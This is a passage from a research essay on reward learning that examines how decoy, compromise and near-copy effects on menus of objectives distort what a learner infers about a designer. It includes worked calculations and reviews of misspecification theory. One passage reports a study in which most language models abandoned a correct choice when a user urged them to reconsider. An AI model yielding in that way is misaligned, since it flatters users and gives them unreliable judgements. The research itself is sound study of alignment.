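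The decoy effect does not seem to depend on people choosing for their own enjoyment. In the reanalysis by Katsimpokis and colleagues, it was nearly as large when people judged which murder suspect was most likely to be guilty as when they chose consumer products.

### Unsettled preferences

Context effects should be strongest in people who have not decided what they want. Two papers from 2026 suggest that this describes many of the people whose feedback trains language models. Neither tests menu composition, because neither added or removed options.

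The first is *Position*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. In it, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have spent years improving how they combine people's ratings without checking whether the ratings express preferences at all. They searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or similar material more than once. In one of them, PRISM, the ratings in 20% of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

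In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Among prompts that meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Someone gave the maximum rating of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

These inconsistencies can change the combined results. The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may be mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable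 on unfamiliar questions and questions about values, and many choices between objectives are both unfamiliar and about values.

The second paper, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), tests whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had supposedly selected and asked them why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the participant did not object. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

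Psychologists call this choice blindness. The experiment is evidence that explanations are a poor check on choices. A designer's sensible reason for preferring an objective doesn't establish that the reason led her to pick it, or that she would pick it again from another menu. The experiment is weaker evidence that participants had no preference when they chose. The rejected answer appeared alone and without its original label, so to notice the swap, participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some people's explanations matched the answer they had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

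### From shoppers to designers

The options likely to be added to a menu of objectives differ from those likely to be added to a menu of products. Suppose that every candidate reward function puts positive weight on both speed and safety and on nothing else, and that the robot optimises each one perfectly in the same environment. Such a menu cannot contain a decoy, because no candidate can make the robot both slower and less safe than another candidate would. If one did, the faster and safer behaviour would score higher under that candidate's own weights, so the robot would have chosen it.

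A menu made by changing the weights on a fixed set of sensible features can easily contain near-copies and extreme options, since a slight change often produces a near-copy and a large one can produce an extreme option. Decoys appear when a candidate leaves out something the designer cares about, rewards something she doesn't, or trains badly. All three flaws are likely when a language model writes the reward functions and a program trains an agent on each, as in Yu and colleagues' work. The decoy effect has the best experimental support of the three effects, but it may have fewer opportunities to occur on menus with a fixed set of sensible features.

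These effects also depend on what the designer sees. If she sees only the weights, she will have trouble recognising a decoy, because she can't tell whether putting −3 on price and −1 on red-eye flights is better or worse than the reverse until she knows which flights the program would buy. A set of weights halfway between two others might still look like a safe compromise. A decoy would be easy to recognise if she saw scores for speed and safety. The results for films and drinks suggest that it would have little or no influence if she saw videos instead.

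Designers are probably more susceptible to these effects when the trade-offs are unfamiliar. Shoppers have some idea of what a better laptop is worth to them, but few people have decided how many minutes of delay they would accept to make a delivery robot slightly safer.

Expertise might help, though there is little evidence either way. Bakshi and colleagues analysed another dataset, MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of chatbot answers. For two sizes of one model, the crowdworkers had a $k$ of 1.81 and the experts 1.14. For models from the same company, the figures were 1.36 and 0.88. But the order reversed for models built on a shared base, at 1.07 and 1.35, and each category had only one or two pairs of models. Knowing how to build AI systems also doesn't guarantee that someone can judge a menu of objectives well. The practitioners in the study by Muslimani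 and colleagues often picked the worse of two reward functions when they saw only the formulas.

More time to choose should weaken a decoy's influence on a designer who has a preference but has not yet worked it out, as it did for Gaudeul and Crosetto's petrol buyers. But it could also strengthen the compromise effect, which tends to grow as people deliberate.

The designer's choice has real consequences, unlike choices in most experiments, but they are remote. Each of her 20 answers has a small effect on a system that she may not deploy for months, and most of the harm from a mistake may fall on other people. Participants in the petrol and gambling experiments were paid within the session and chose only for themselves. Higher stakes could make a designer more careful, but having to defend her answer to colleagues could push her towards whichever objective is easiest to justify, as it did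 with Simonson's students.

### When a language model makes the choice

Some systems replace the person with a language model, as Ma and colleagues did to compare racing drivers. The menu can affect a model's choices too. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models pick the best of two or three chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts, making 138,400 judgements in total.

The test compared two menus of three answers. Both menus included the same answer from one model and the same answer from a second, unrelated model. The third answer came from the first model's sibling on one menu and from an equally strong but unrelated model on the other. When the sibling's answer was present, the odds of people choosing the second model's answer over the first's were about 10% higher, equivalent to its share of choices between those two rising from 50% to 52.5%. The 95% interval for this combined figure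 excluded zero.

Much of this small effect may come from pooling different prompts. Sibling models tend to do well on the same prompts, so a sibling takes picks from the first model mainly where that model would have won. This can shift the overall odds even if the judge follows the Luce choice rule on every prompt. When the team compared odds within each prompt, the average increase was only about 3%, and the interval included zero. The within-prompt comparison is the relevant one for a learner that interprets choices from one menu at a time. On it, two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear effect of about 13%, while the other two showed none. None of the four judges is among the strongest current models.

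The best comparison of decoy effects in people and language models comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). In this study, a digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, after receiving that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. When people and their twins were given the same new product choices, only the people showed a decoy effect. Neither showed a compromise effect.

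Having a twin answer for the designer might therefore remove one bias, but it would probably introduce larger errors. Across the project's 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. The twins scored 0.75 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.63, while a language model given no information about the person scored 0.73.

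The twins' resistance to decoys might not extend to famous experiments. Peng and colleagues also tested default effects, people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. In a well-known question about organ donation, the twins showed a strong default effect, while their human counterparts showed none. In a new question about green energy, only the humans showed the effect. This is probably because the classic result was in the language model's training data. A textbook decoy problem could therefore be a misleading test of how a language model would choose between new objectives.

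The wording around a menu can affect which option a language model chooses. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some prompts framed the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, and others framed it as a practical necessity. On average, the models chose the expensive product more than twice as often when the purchase was framed as a pleasure. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably less affected. Every menu had two options, so the experiment did not test for decoy, compromise or similarity effects.

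A language model that judges objectives in a designer's place may also simply repeat her opinion if she mentions which one she favours. Wu told fifteen models, without any pressure, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine almost always noticed the mistake. But when Wu correctly stated their choice, said the other answer was much better and urged them to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

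## How far would a learner that ignores the menu misread the designer?

A context-blind learner makes only a small error when it interprets a single answer, but the error can become large when it combines many answers. The figures below are only illustrative because we lack experiments on how menus affect real designers. They apply the sizes of the three effects in studies of human choice to the delivery robot.

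The careful objective (speed 4, safety 6) is again the target and the brisk one (speed 6, safety 4) the competitor. In the registered report by Hasan and colleagues, the target's relative share was 0.60 instead of 0.50, so the decoy multiplied the odds of picking the target over the competitor by 1.5. In logarithms this becomes an addition to the Boltzmann model:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{brisk})} = \beta\,\big(V_{\text{careful}} - V_{\text{brisk}}\big) + \delta, \qquad \delta = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

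Here $V$ is the true reward of the behaviour each objective produces, and $\delta$ is the decoy's contribution. A context-blind learner leaves out $\delta$, so it attributes the decoy's influence to the designer's true reward. The calculations exclude the few cases where the designer picks the decoy.

### One answer

Suppose the learner initially thinks the designer is equally likely to prefer the careful objective or the brisk one. On a menu of just those two, she would pick the one she prefers 70% of the time. If she picks the careful objective from a menu that also includes the decoy, the context-blind learner becomes 70% confident that she prefers it.

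A learner that knew the size of the shift would be slightly less confident. With the decoy present, a designer who prefers the careful objective picks it 78% of the time, and one who prefers the brisk objective picks the careful one 39% of the time. The correct posterior is therefore 0.78/(0.78 + 0.39), or 67%. If she picks the brisk objective despite the decoy, the correct posterior is 73%, and the context-blind learner again infers 70%.

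An error of three percentage points would rarely matter. The two learners would make the same guess about her preference after either answer, and that guess would be right 69% of the time, compared with 70% if the menu had no decoy.

### Many answers

Suppose the designer has a weaker preference, 55:45 for the brisk objective, and answers many questions with the same kind of decoy. Without the decoy, her odds of picking the careful objective over the brisk one would be 45/55, or 0.82. The decoy raises them to 1.23, so she picks the careful objective 55% of the time. The learner infers that she prefers it by about 55:45, the reverse of her real preference, and becomes more certain of this as she answers more questions.

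Let $\theta$ stand for $\beta(V_{\text{careful}} - V_{\text{brisk}})$, which is negative when she prefers the brisk objective. With enough answers, the learner's estimate approaches $\theta + \delta$, and this has the wrong sign whenever

$$-\delta < \theta < 0$$

The learner gets the direction of the designer's preference backwards when she prefers the competitor and her true log-odds are smaller than the shift. With a shift of 0.405, this happens whenever she prefers the brisk objective by less than 60:40. If she preferred it by exactly 60:40, the learner would infer that she was indifferent, and if she were indifferent, it would infer that she preferred the careful objective by 60:40.

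The threshold always equals the relative share, which makes it easy to see how much depends on the choice of study. The table uses the house-rent experiment and several results from the registered report.

| Source of the estimate | Relative share | Shift | Preferences for brisk that reverse | How a 55:45 preference for brisk looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House experiment | 0.52 | 0.08 | weaker than 52:48 | 53:47 for brisk |
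| Registered report, weakest condition | 0.544 | 0.18 | weaker than 54:46 | 51:49 for brisk |
| Registered report, new products | 0.58 | 0.32 | weaker than 58:42 | 53:47 for careful |
| Registered report, all products | 0.60 | 0.41 | weaker than 60:40 | 55:45 for careful |
| Registered report, strongest condition | 0.701 | 0.85 | weaker than 70:30 | 66:34 for careful |

The learner can still infer the direction of a stronger preference, but it takes longer. If the designer prefers the brisk objective by 70:30, a shift of 0.405 makes the preference look like 61:39. A learner deciding whether the designer favors the brisk objective 70:30 or disfavors it 30:70 would need nearly twice as many answers to reach the same confidence as it would without the shift.

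How quickly the learner becomes convinced of a reversed preference depends on the evidence in each answer. Statisticians often measure evidence in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. One nat multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by about 2.7, and 0.69 nats doubles them. Suppose the learner is deciding between a 55:45 preference for the careful objective and a 55:45 preference for the brisk one. Each pick of the careful objective counts as ln(55/45), or 0.20 nats, for the first hypothesis, and each pick of the brisk one counts as 0.20 nats against it. If the designer really prefers the brisk objective but the decoy is always present, the expected evidence for the wrong hypothesis is

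$$(0.551 - 0.449) \times 0.201 \approx 0.020 \text{ nats per menu}$$

After 20 menus, the number Mindermann and colleagues used in each experiment, the expected total is 0.41 nats, or odds of 1.5 to 1 for the wrong hypothesis. After 200 menus it is 4.1 nats, or 60 to 1. Chance has a large effect over 20 menus, after which the learner would favour the wrong hypothesis 59% of the time, the right one 25% of the time and be undecided otherwise. After 200 menus it would favour the wrong one 92% of the time.

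The answers are still informative. From the same 200 menus, a learner that knew the shift would expect to reach odds of about 50 to 1 for the right hypothesis. It would see that the designer picked the careful objective less often than someone who preferred that objective would have with a decoy favoring it.

### From log-odds to reward

Dividing the shift by $\beta$ converts it to units of reward. Mindermann and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$, so a shift of 0.405 equals 0.81 points. Two random flights in their flight shop typically differ by about 30 points, so if one flight in each random pair had a decoy, it would reverse the designer's preference in only about 1% of pairs.

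Their method of selecting menus should also help. It scores a menu by the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the part that comes from the designer's own inconsistency, which steers it away from menus on which she would be nearly indifferent. But once the learner has worked out her main priorities, the remaining hypotheses probably differ over smaller amounts of reward, where a shift matters more. Real designers may also be less consistent than the simulated one. If $\beta$ were a quarter as large and the shift in log-odds stayed the same, the decoy would be worth 3.2 points instead of 0.81.

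A reversed preference can make the delivery robot act wrongly. Suppose the designer's true reward is the safety score plus 1.2 times the speed score. The brisk objective is worth 11.2 to her and the careful one 10.8. With $\beta$ at 0.5, this gives the 55:45 preference from above. After seeing enough menus that include the decoy, the learner infers a weight on speed of about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

The robot later has to choose between two routes it never encountered in training.

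| Route | Speed | Safety | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a busy car park | 9 | 3 | 13.8 | 10.2 |
| Along the pavement | 4 | 8 | 12.8 | 11.2 |

The designer would want the robot to cut through the car park, but it takes the pavement and the parcel arrives late. She loses 1 point of true reward, although the two objectives on the menu differed by only 0.4. The robot would make the same kind of mistake whenever gaining a point of speed means giving up between 0.8 and 1.2 points of safety.

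The mistake could also be dangerous. If the decoy were instead worse than the brisk objective (speed 5, safety 3), a designer with a true weight of 0.8 on speed would appear to have a weight of 1.2, and her robot would drive through the car park when she wanted it on the pavement.

### Near-copies

Near-copies can shift the odds further than decoys do. In the experiment by Bobu and colleagues, 41% of people chose the left-hand route when it faced three similar routes on the right, which leaves just under 20% for each of the three on average. A context-blind learner would infer that the left-hand route had an advantage over each of the others of

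$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.41}{0.197} \approx \frac{0.73}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$ this is about 1.5 points of reward. But people had shown almost no preference when choosing between the left-hand route and only one alternative.

If $n$ near-copies split their support equally and the rival option keeps all of its own, the log-odds of each copy against the rival fall by $\ln n$. Two copies therefore reverse any preference for the copied option weaker than 67:33, and three copies reverse any weaker than 75:25.

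*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) works through a case in which 60% of people like one kind of message, 40% like another, and the menu has two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. Each popular message gets 30% of the choices, and the less popular one gets 40%. A learner that ignores the menu infers that the less popular kind is better by ln(4/3), or 0.29 in log-odds.

They also produced the reversal in a trained reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. The question was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and the candidates were short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. Another copy of GPT-4 played the annotators and was told to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the menu had one or three. A reward model trained on pairs almost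 always scored the GPT-4 answers higher, as it should. A model trained on menus of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher and predicted the annotators' choices less accurately than a coin toss.

Equal splitting predicts this, since each GPT-4 answer gets 23% of the picks and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The experiment used a single question and simulated annotators whose tastes varied by design, so it is good evidence of how a reward model handles split support, but not of whether one person's choices would split this way.

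Software that fills menus at random can cause the same reversal. Suppose a proportion $\zeta$ of the candidates it writes are of the popular kind, and each menu has $n$ of them. Xu and colleagues show that a learner with one value for each kind gets their order wrong if the proportion of people who prefer the popular kind is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}$$

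$F$ is the popular kind's average share of the menu, counting only menus on which both kinds appear. A learner that thought the two kinds equally good would expect people to pick the popular kind in proportion to its share of the menu. If people pick it less often than $F$, the learner infers that it is worse. When 80% of candidates are of the popular kind, $F$ is 50% for menus of two, 66% for menus of four and 70% for menus of five. So a language model that gets better at writing the kind of objective most designers want could make the reversal more likely.

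Near-copies also affect how much the learner infers from each pick. Suppose a menu has the brisk objective and three near-copies of the careful one, and the designer treats the copies as a single option. The learner again starts by assigning equal probability to a 70:30 preference for the brisk objective and a 70:30 preference for the careful one.

| Designer's pick | Correct confidence in the kind she picked | Context-blind learner's confidence |
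|---|---|---|
| One of the three careful objectives | 70% | 61% |
| The brisk objective | 70% | 78% |

Bobu and colleagues describe this pattern as under-learning from choices in crowded parts of the menu and over-learning from choices in sparse ones. If the designer really prefers careful objectives by 70:30, the over-learning outweighs the under-learning. On average, each menu gives the learner 0.067 nats of evidence for the wrong hypothesis, which amounts to odds of 3.8 to 1 after 20 menus. A decoy with the average effect could not reverse a preference this strong.

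Showing only two options at a time prevents copies from splitting support within a menu, but copies can still distort rewards learned from several people. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-duplicates can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns from pairwise comparisons. That method fits a Bradley-Terry model with a penalty on large rewards. When the data cover every pair equally, it ranks options by their average win rate, so an option with many copies counts many times in every other option's average.

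Suppose a group of designers prefers the careful objective to the brisk one by 60:40. The careful objective wins 55% of comparisons against a third objective that makes the robot quiet, and the brisk one wins 70%. The careful objective therefore has the higher average win rate, 57.5% against 55%. If the dataset also contains a duplicate of the quiet objective, the careful objective's average falls to 56.7% and the brisk one's rises to 60%, so the brisk objective moves ahead even though no designer has changed her mind. The reversal depends on differences between designers, because win rates like these are impossible if everyone's answers follow the same Bradley-Terry model.

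Pairwise menus also limit what a learner can infer about correlated preferences. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied a choice model in which people who like one option more than average may also tend to like certain others. They prove that these correlations can be learned from picks from menus of three, but not from pairwise comparisons. A learner that only shows pairs therefore cannot work out from the answers which options people treat as substitutes.

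### Middle options

In the camera experiment, people split evenly between the two cheaper models until a more expensive one was added. Kruis and colleagues round the shares on the larger menu to 25%, 50% and 25%, from cheapest to most expensive. A context-blind learner would infer that the middle camera was better than the cheapest by $\ln 2/\beta$, or about 0.69/$\beta$, although people had shown no preference between the two. This error is larger than the average shift from a decoy, but it comes from one small experiment. The reanalysed studies gave an average relative share of about 0.54 for the compromise effect, which implies a spurious advantage of only 0.16/$\beta$.

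The effect on the robot depends on what kinds of reward the learner considers. If the learner gives each objective a separate value, it overrates the middle one. If it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of speed and safety, it cannot overrate the middle one when the menu consists of the brisk objective, the careful one and the extreme one (speed 2, safety 8), because the careful objective scores exactly halfway between the other two whatever the weights are. The learner has to explain the extra picks of the careful objective by changing the weights.

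Suppose the designer puts a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, and $\beta$ is 1. Without a compromise effect, she would choose the brisk, careful and extreme objectives 47%, 32% and 21% of the time. If being in the middle doubles the careful objective's odds against each of the others, she would choose them 36%, 48% and 16% of the time. A learner that ignores the menu would fit these choices best with weights of 0.575 and 0.425, a quarter of the way from her true weights to the equal weights at which all three objectives would tie. It would still infer that she cares more about speed, but would underestimate how much more. She would give up 1.5 points of safety for a point of speed, while the learner would estimate 1.35.

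### Why the real errors could be smaller or larger

The decoy calculations apply a population average from hypothetical purchases to a single designer, but very different individuals could produce that average. If one shopper in five always took the option the decoy favours, while the other four ignored the decoy and split evenly, the average relative share would still be 0.60. If designers varied in the same way, a context-blind learner would make no error with four in five, but it would infer that the fifth strongly preferred whichever objective had a decoy, whatever she wanted.

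Even if everyone is equally susceptible, 0.405 is the right shift only for people who would otherwise choose the two products equally often. If each shopper leaned 70:30 towards one product, and the two products took turns as the target, the shift would have to be 0.48 to produce an average of 0.60 across menus.

The 200-menu figure probably overstates the error for a single designer. Hasan and colleagues asked each participant only 12 questions, partly because researchers think context effects weaken when people make many similar choices. The figure would be more realistic for a learner that pools 12 answers from each of 17 designers with similar preferences.

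The errors also add up only if most of the decoys favour the same objective. Suppose half the menus have a decoy that helps the careful objective and half have one that helps the brisk objective. A designer with a 55:45 preference for the brisk one would then pick the careful one 55% of the time on the first half and 35% on the second. A learner that ignores the menu would infer a preference of 54.8:45.2, which is almost exactly right. To reverse the inferred preference, about three quarters of the decoys would have to favour the careful objective. If the other menus had no decoy, it would be enough for about half the menus to have a decoy favouring the careful objective. Randomly composed menus may well be balanced, but a language model that writes one good careful objective and several flawed versions of it would produce decoys that all favour the careful objective.

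All these calculations also assume that the designer has a fixed preference that the learner could misread. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations seem relevant. They accept that someone who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a learner can reasonably use. But they distinguish this from variation that follows features a learner should ignore, such as wording or the order of the options. A designer's 55:45 preference might describe only how she answers when the menu has two options. If so, her different answers when there is a third option are not simply errors, and the learner would need some other reason to assume that her answers to the two-option menu show what she wants.

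## When do errors in the model of the human become serious errors in the inferred objective?

The learner in the delivery robot example goes wrong because none of its hypotheses accounts for the decoy's influence. Statisticians have worked out in general terms what happens to such a learner. Reward-learning researchers disagree about how wrong a model of the person has to be before it does real harm, partly because they measure harm differently.

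### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule moves probability towards the hypotheses that predict the data best, whether or not any of them is true. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a fixed set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed in a very general setting that the posterior gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real source of the data:

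$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the true probability of pick $a$, and $q(a)$ is its probability under the hypothesis. $D$ is the average evidence per answer, in nats, that favors the true probabilities over the hypothesis.

The earlier designer prefers the brisk objective by 55:45 but, with a decoy on every menu, picks the careful one 55% of the time. The true hypothesis has a divergence of about 0.020 nats, while the false hypothesis that she prefers the careful objective by 55:45 has a divergence of almost zero. The false hypothesis fits her answers so closely that there is no sign of a problem in the data.

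The model's misfit shows up only if the menus vary. Suppose the designer is indifferent and half the menus include the decoy, so she picks the careful objective 60% of the time on those menus and 50% on the rest. A context-blind learner that can consider any strength of preference settles on 55%, which is wrong for both kinds of menu, and it grows more confident in that estimate as it sees more choices.

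Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle. Suppose the designer prefers the brisk objective by 60:40, the decoy brings her picks to 50:50, and the learner considers only a 55:45 preference either way. The two hypotheses are equally far from the 50:50 rate at which she picks, and each answer is equally likely to move the learner 0.2 nats towards either one. After 400 answers, there is a 45% chance that the learner gives odds of at least 20 to 1 for one hypothesis, which is as likely to have the direction of her preference wrong as right.

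Collecting more data does not help with this kind of error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes this point for learners with a wrong model of the environment. The error in the estimated reward has one term for the wrong model and another for the limited number of answers, and only the second shrinks as the learner gets more answers.

When a learner chooses its own menus, the hypothesis that best fits the data depends on which menus it shows, and its current beliefs determine which it shows next. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents in this position and note that they sometimes never settle on an action.

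### Can a small error in the model do a lot of damage?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. The pessimistic answer applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any model of the person, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers.

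The person constructed in the proof behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under her true reward she strongly favours a narrow range of actions around those in the data. The range can be so narrow that the overall divergence is tiny. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist. The construction is also far more limited with a menu of five objectives, since any bias that greatly changes the probability of a common pick produces a large divergence.

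Their optimistic result is a bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. The squared error grows at most in proportion to the divergence, so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

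The bound requires that exactly one set of reward parameters fit the data best, and that both the person's behaviour and the model be strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each choice's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, forms a single dome with a curvature of at least $c$ everywhere. Roughly, an option that has started to lose appeal as a parameter rises must not regain it as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates strong log-concavity. Going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, because the person changes her route as the rewards change.

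On a menu of proxy rewards, each proxy produces fixed behaviour, so its value to the designer is a weighted sum of fixed features. The Boltzmann model is then always log-concave in the weights, but the log-likelihood is flat in any direction along which the options never differ. If no option on any menu involves lava, $c$ is zero and the bound does not limit the error in the weight on lava. The bound is also weak if the learner considers very strong preferences, because near-certain choices reveal little about how strong a preference is.

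Do context effects satisfy the condition on the person's side? A decoy that adds a constant to the log-odds does. One whose influence fades quickly as preferences get stronger might not, because raising the target's true reward could then make her less likely to pick it. But with unlimited data only the model's curvature matters. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to her picks, which is lowest at $\tilde\theta$. Then

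$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; D(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

The first inequality follows from the curvature. The second holds because $L$ is the divergence plus a constant, and a divergence cannot be negative. So the bound covers a context-blind learner whatever form the context effect takes, provided the learner's menus vary in every feature that matters.

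The bound does not rule out errors that matter. For an indifferent designer, a decoy that shifts her picks to 60:40 produces a divergence of 0.020 nats and an error of 0.41 in log-odds. If the learner considers preferences no stronger than 60:40, $c$ is 0.24 and the bound is also 0.41. If it considers preferences up to 98:2, the bound loosens to 1.4. An error of 0.41 is in proportion to its cause, but it can still reverse a weak preference.

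Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in small grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated people who planned short-sightedly or misjudged the physics. They then modelled real players using recorded games from 10 people. As the learner's model moved closer to the real behaviour, the reward error fell without sudden jumps. In each experiment, the learner inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and none of the biases depended on which other options were available.

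Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how this work measures error. Two reward functions that are both close to zero can have very similar parameters and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. They also point out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, so the uniqueness condition rarely holds. Their own measure rescales the rewards before comparing them, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones.

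Skalse and Abate prove that if small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model, then no limit on the behavioural discrepancy, however strict, guarantees an error below 1 by this measure. The robot example shows why. A designer who prefers the careful objective by 51:49 behaves almost exactly like one who prefers the brisk objective by 51:49, but they rank the two objectives in opposite order.

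The two papers are compatible because one measures how far the estimate moves, and the other measures whether it gets the direction of a preference right, counting weak and strong preferences equally. For a menu of objectives, neither measure alone shows how serious an error is. Reversing a weak preference does little harm on the objectives the designer saw, but it can do more in deployment, as it did when the delivery robot chose the wrong route.

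### Errors that vary from one comparison to the next

Skalse and Abate also report that a wrong rationality parameter does not change the inferred ranking. If $\beta$ is really 1 and the learner assumes 0.5, the learner doubles every reward but keeps their order. The ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct if $\beta$ varies between comparisons.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which people compare each pair of options A, B, and C equally often. A is the best and C the worst, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. In one setting, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. The majority picks the better option in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%.

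In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention, plus a term for defaults such as the order of the options or how much one stands out. The decoy's contribution $\delta$ would be part of the defaults term. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate these parts, because for any rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. A 60:40 split on menus that all contain the same decoy is therefore equally good evidence of a preference and of a decoy effect.

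In 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models, excluding ties, Xing found a significant but small violation of the rule that odds multiply along a chain. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was inconsistent with the rule, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. A model that assumes the rule loses roughly 0.0013 bits of information per vote as a result. As with the larger study by Bakshi and colleagues, pooling different voters and prompts could produce this pattern, and Xing does not claim that limited attention caused it.

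Assuming less about people can also limit what a system can infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. Knowing only that her performance approaches the best possible is not enough to recover her full preferences, since she may reveal nothing about how she ranks the inferior options. Assuming Boltzmann choice guarantees that her preferences can be recovered, but to fit that model perfectly she would have to estimate the value of every option exactly.

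### Treating a systematic error as noise

Treating a systematic bias as random error was the most damaging mistake in the simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). The paper simulated eight kinds of human irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. The main tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The other tests used a 5-by-5 grid with holes to avoid and a simulation of a car merging into traffic.

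They scored the learner by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower is better, and with 64 equally likely rewards, a learner that ignored the data would score 4.16. When the learner had the right model of the person, its score varied somewhat with the kind of irrationality. Assuming Boltzmann choice with a $\beta$ of 10 instead changed the score far more, in both the random problems and the driving simulation. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior.

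A learner can do worse than its prior only by becoming confident of something false. The delivery robot's learner does this after 200 menus with the same decoy, when its log loss is typically about 4.1. A learner that never asked a question would have a log loss of 0.69.

A bias can even help the learner if the learner models it correctly. The driving simulation had four possible rewards, so a learner that ignored the data would score 1.386 (lower is better). A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, and the learner scored 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the learner's score improved to 0.690. A decoy of known strength could help in the same way. Suppose a learner wants to know whether a designer prefers the brisk objective by 90:10 or by 95:5. A decoy of average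 strength that favours the careful objective moves these to 86:14 and 93:7, and each answer then provides 38% more evidence.

The learner often inferred the objective better with an inexact model of the human's irrationality than with the Boltzmann assumption. This held when it knew the kind of irrationality but not its degree, and when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. The result is encouraging for modeling the decoy effect, whose usual direction is fairly reliable, but less so for the compromise effect, which reverses in some people.

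These results all come from simulations, and the simulated biases are more consistent than context effects. A short-sighted person is short-sighted in every choice, but different decoys can favour different objectives. Chan and colleagues' warning therefore applies most directly to menus whose decoys all favour the same objective.

### Options the designer never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

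Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated 24 cases of each in grid worlds with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Regret here is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options instead of the right one.

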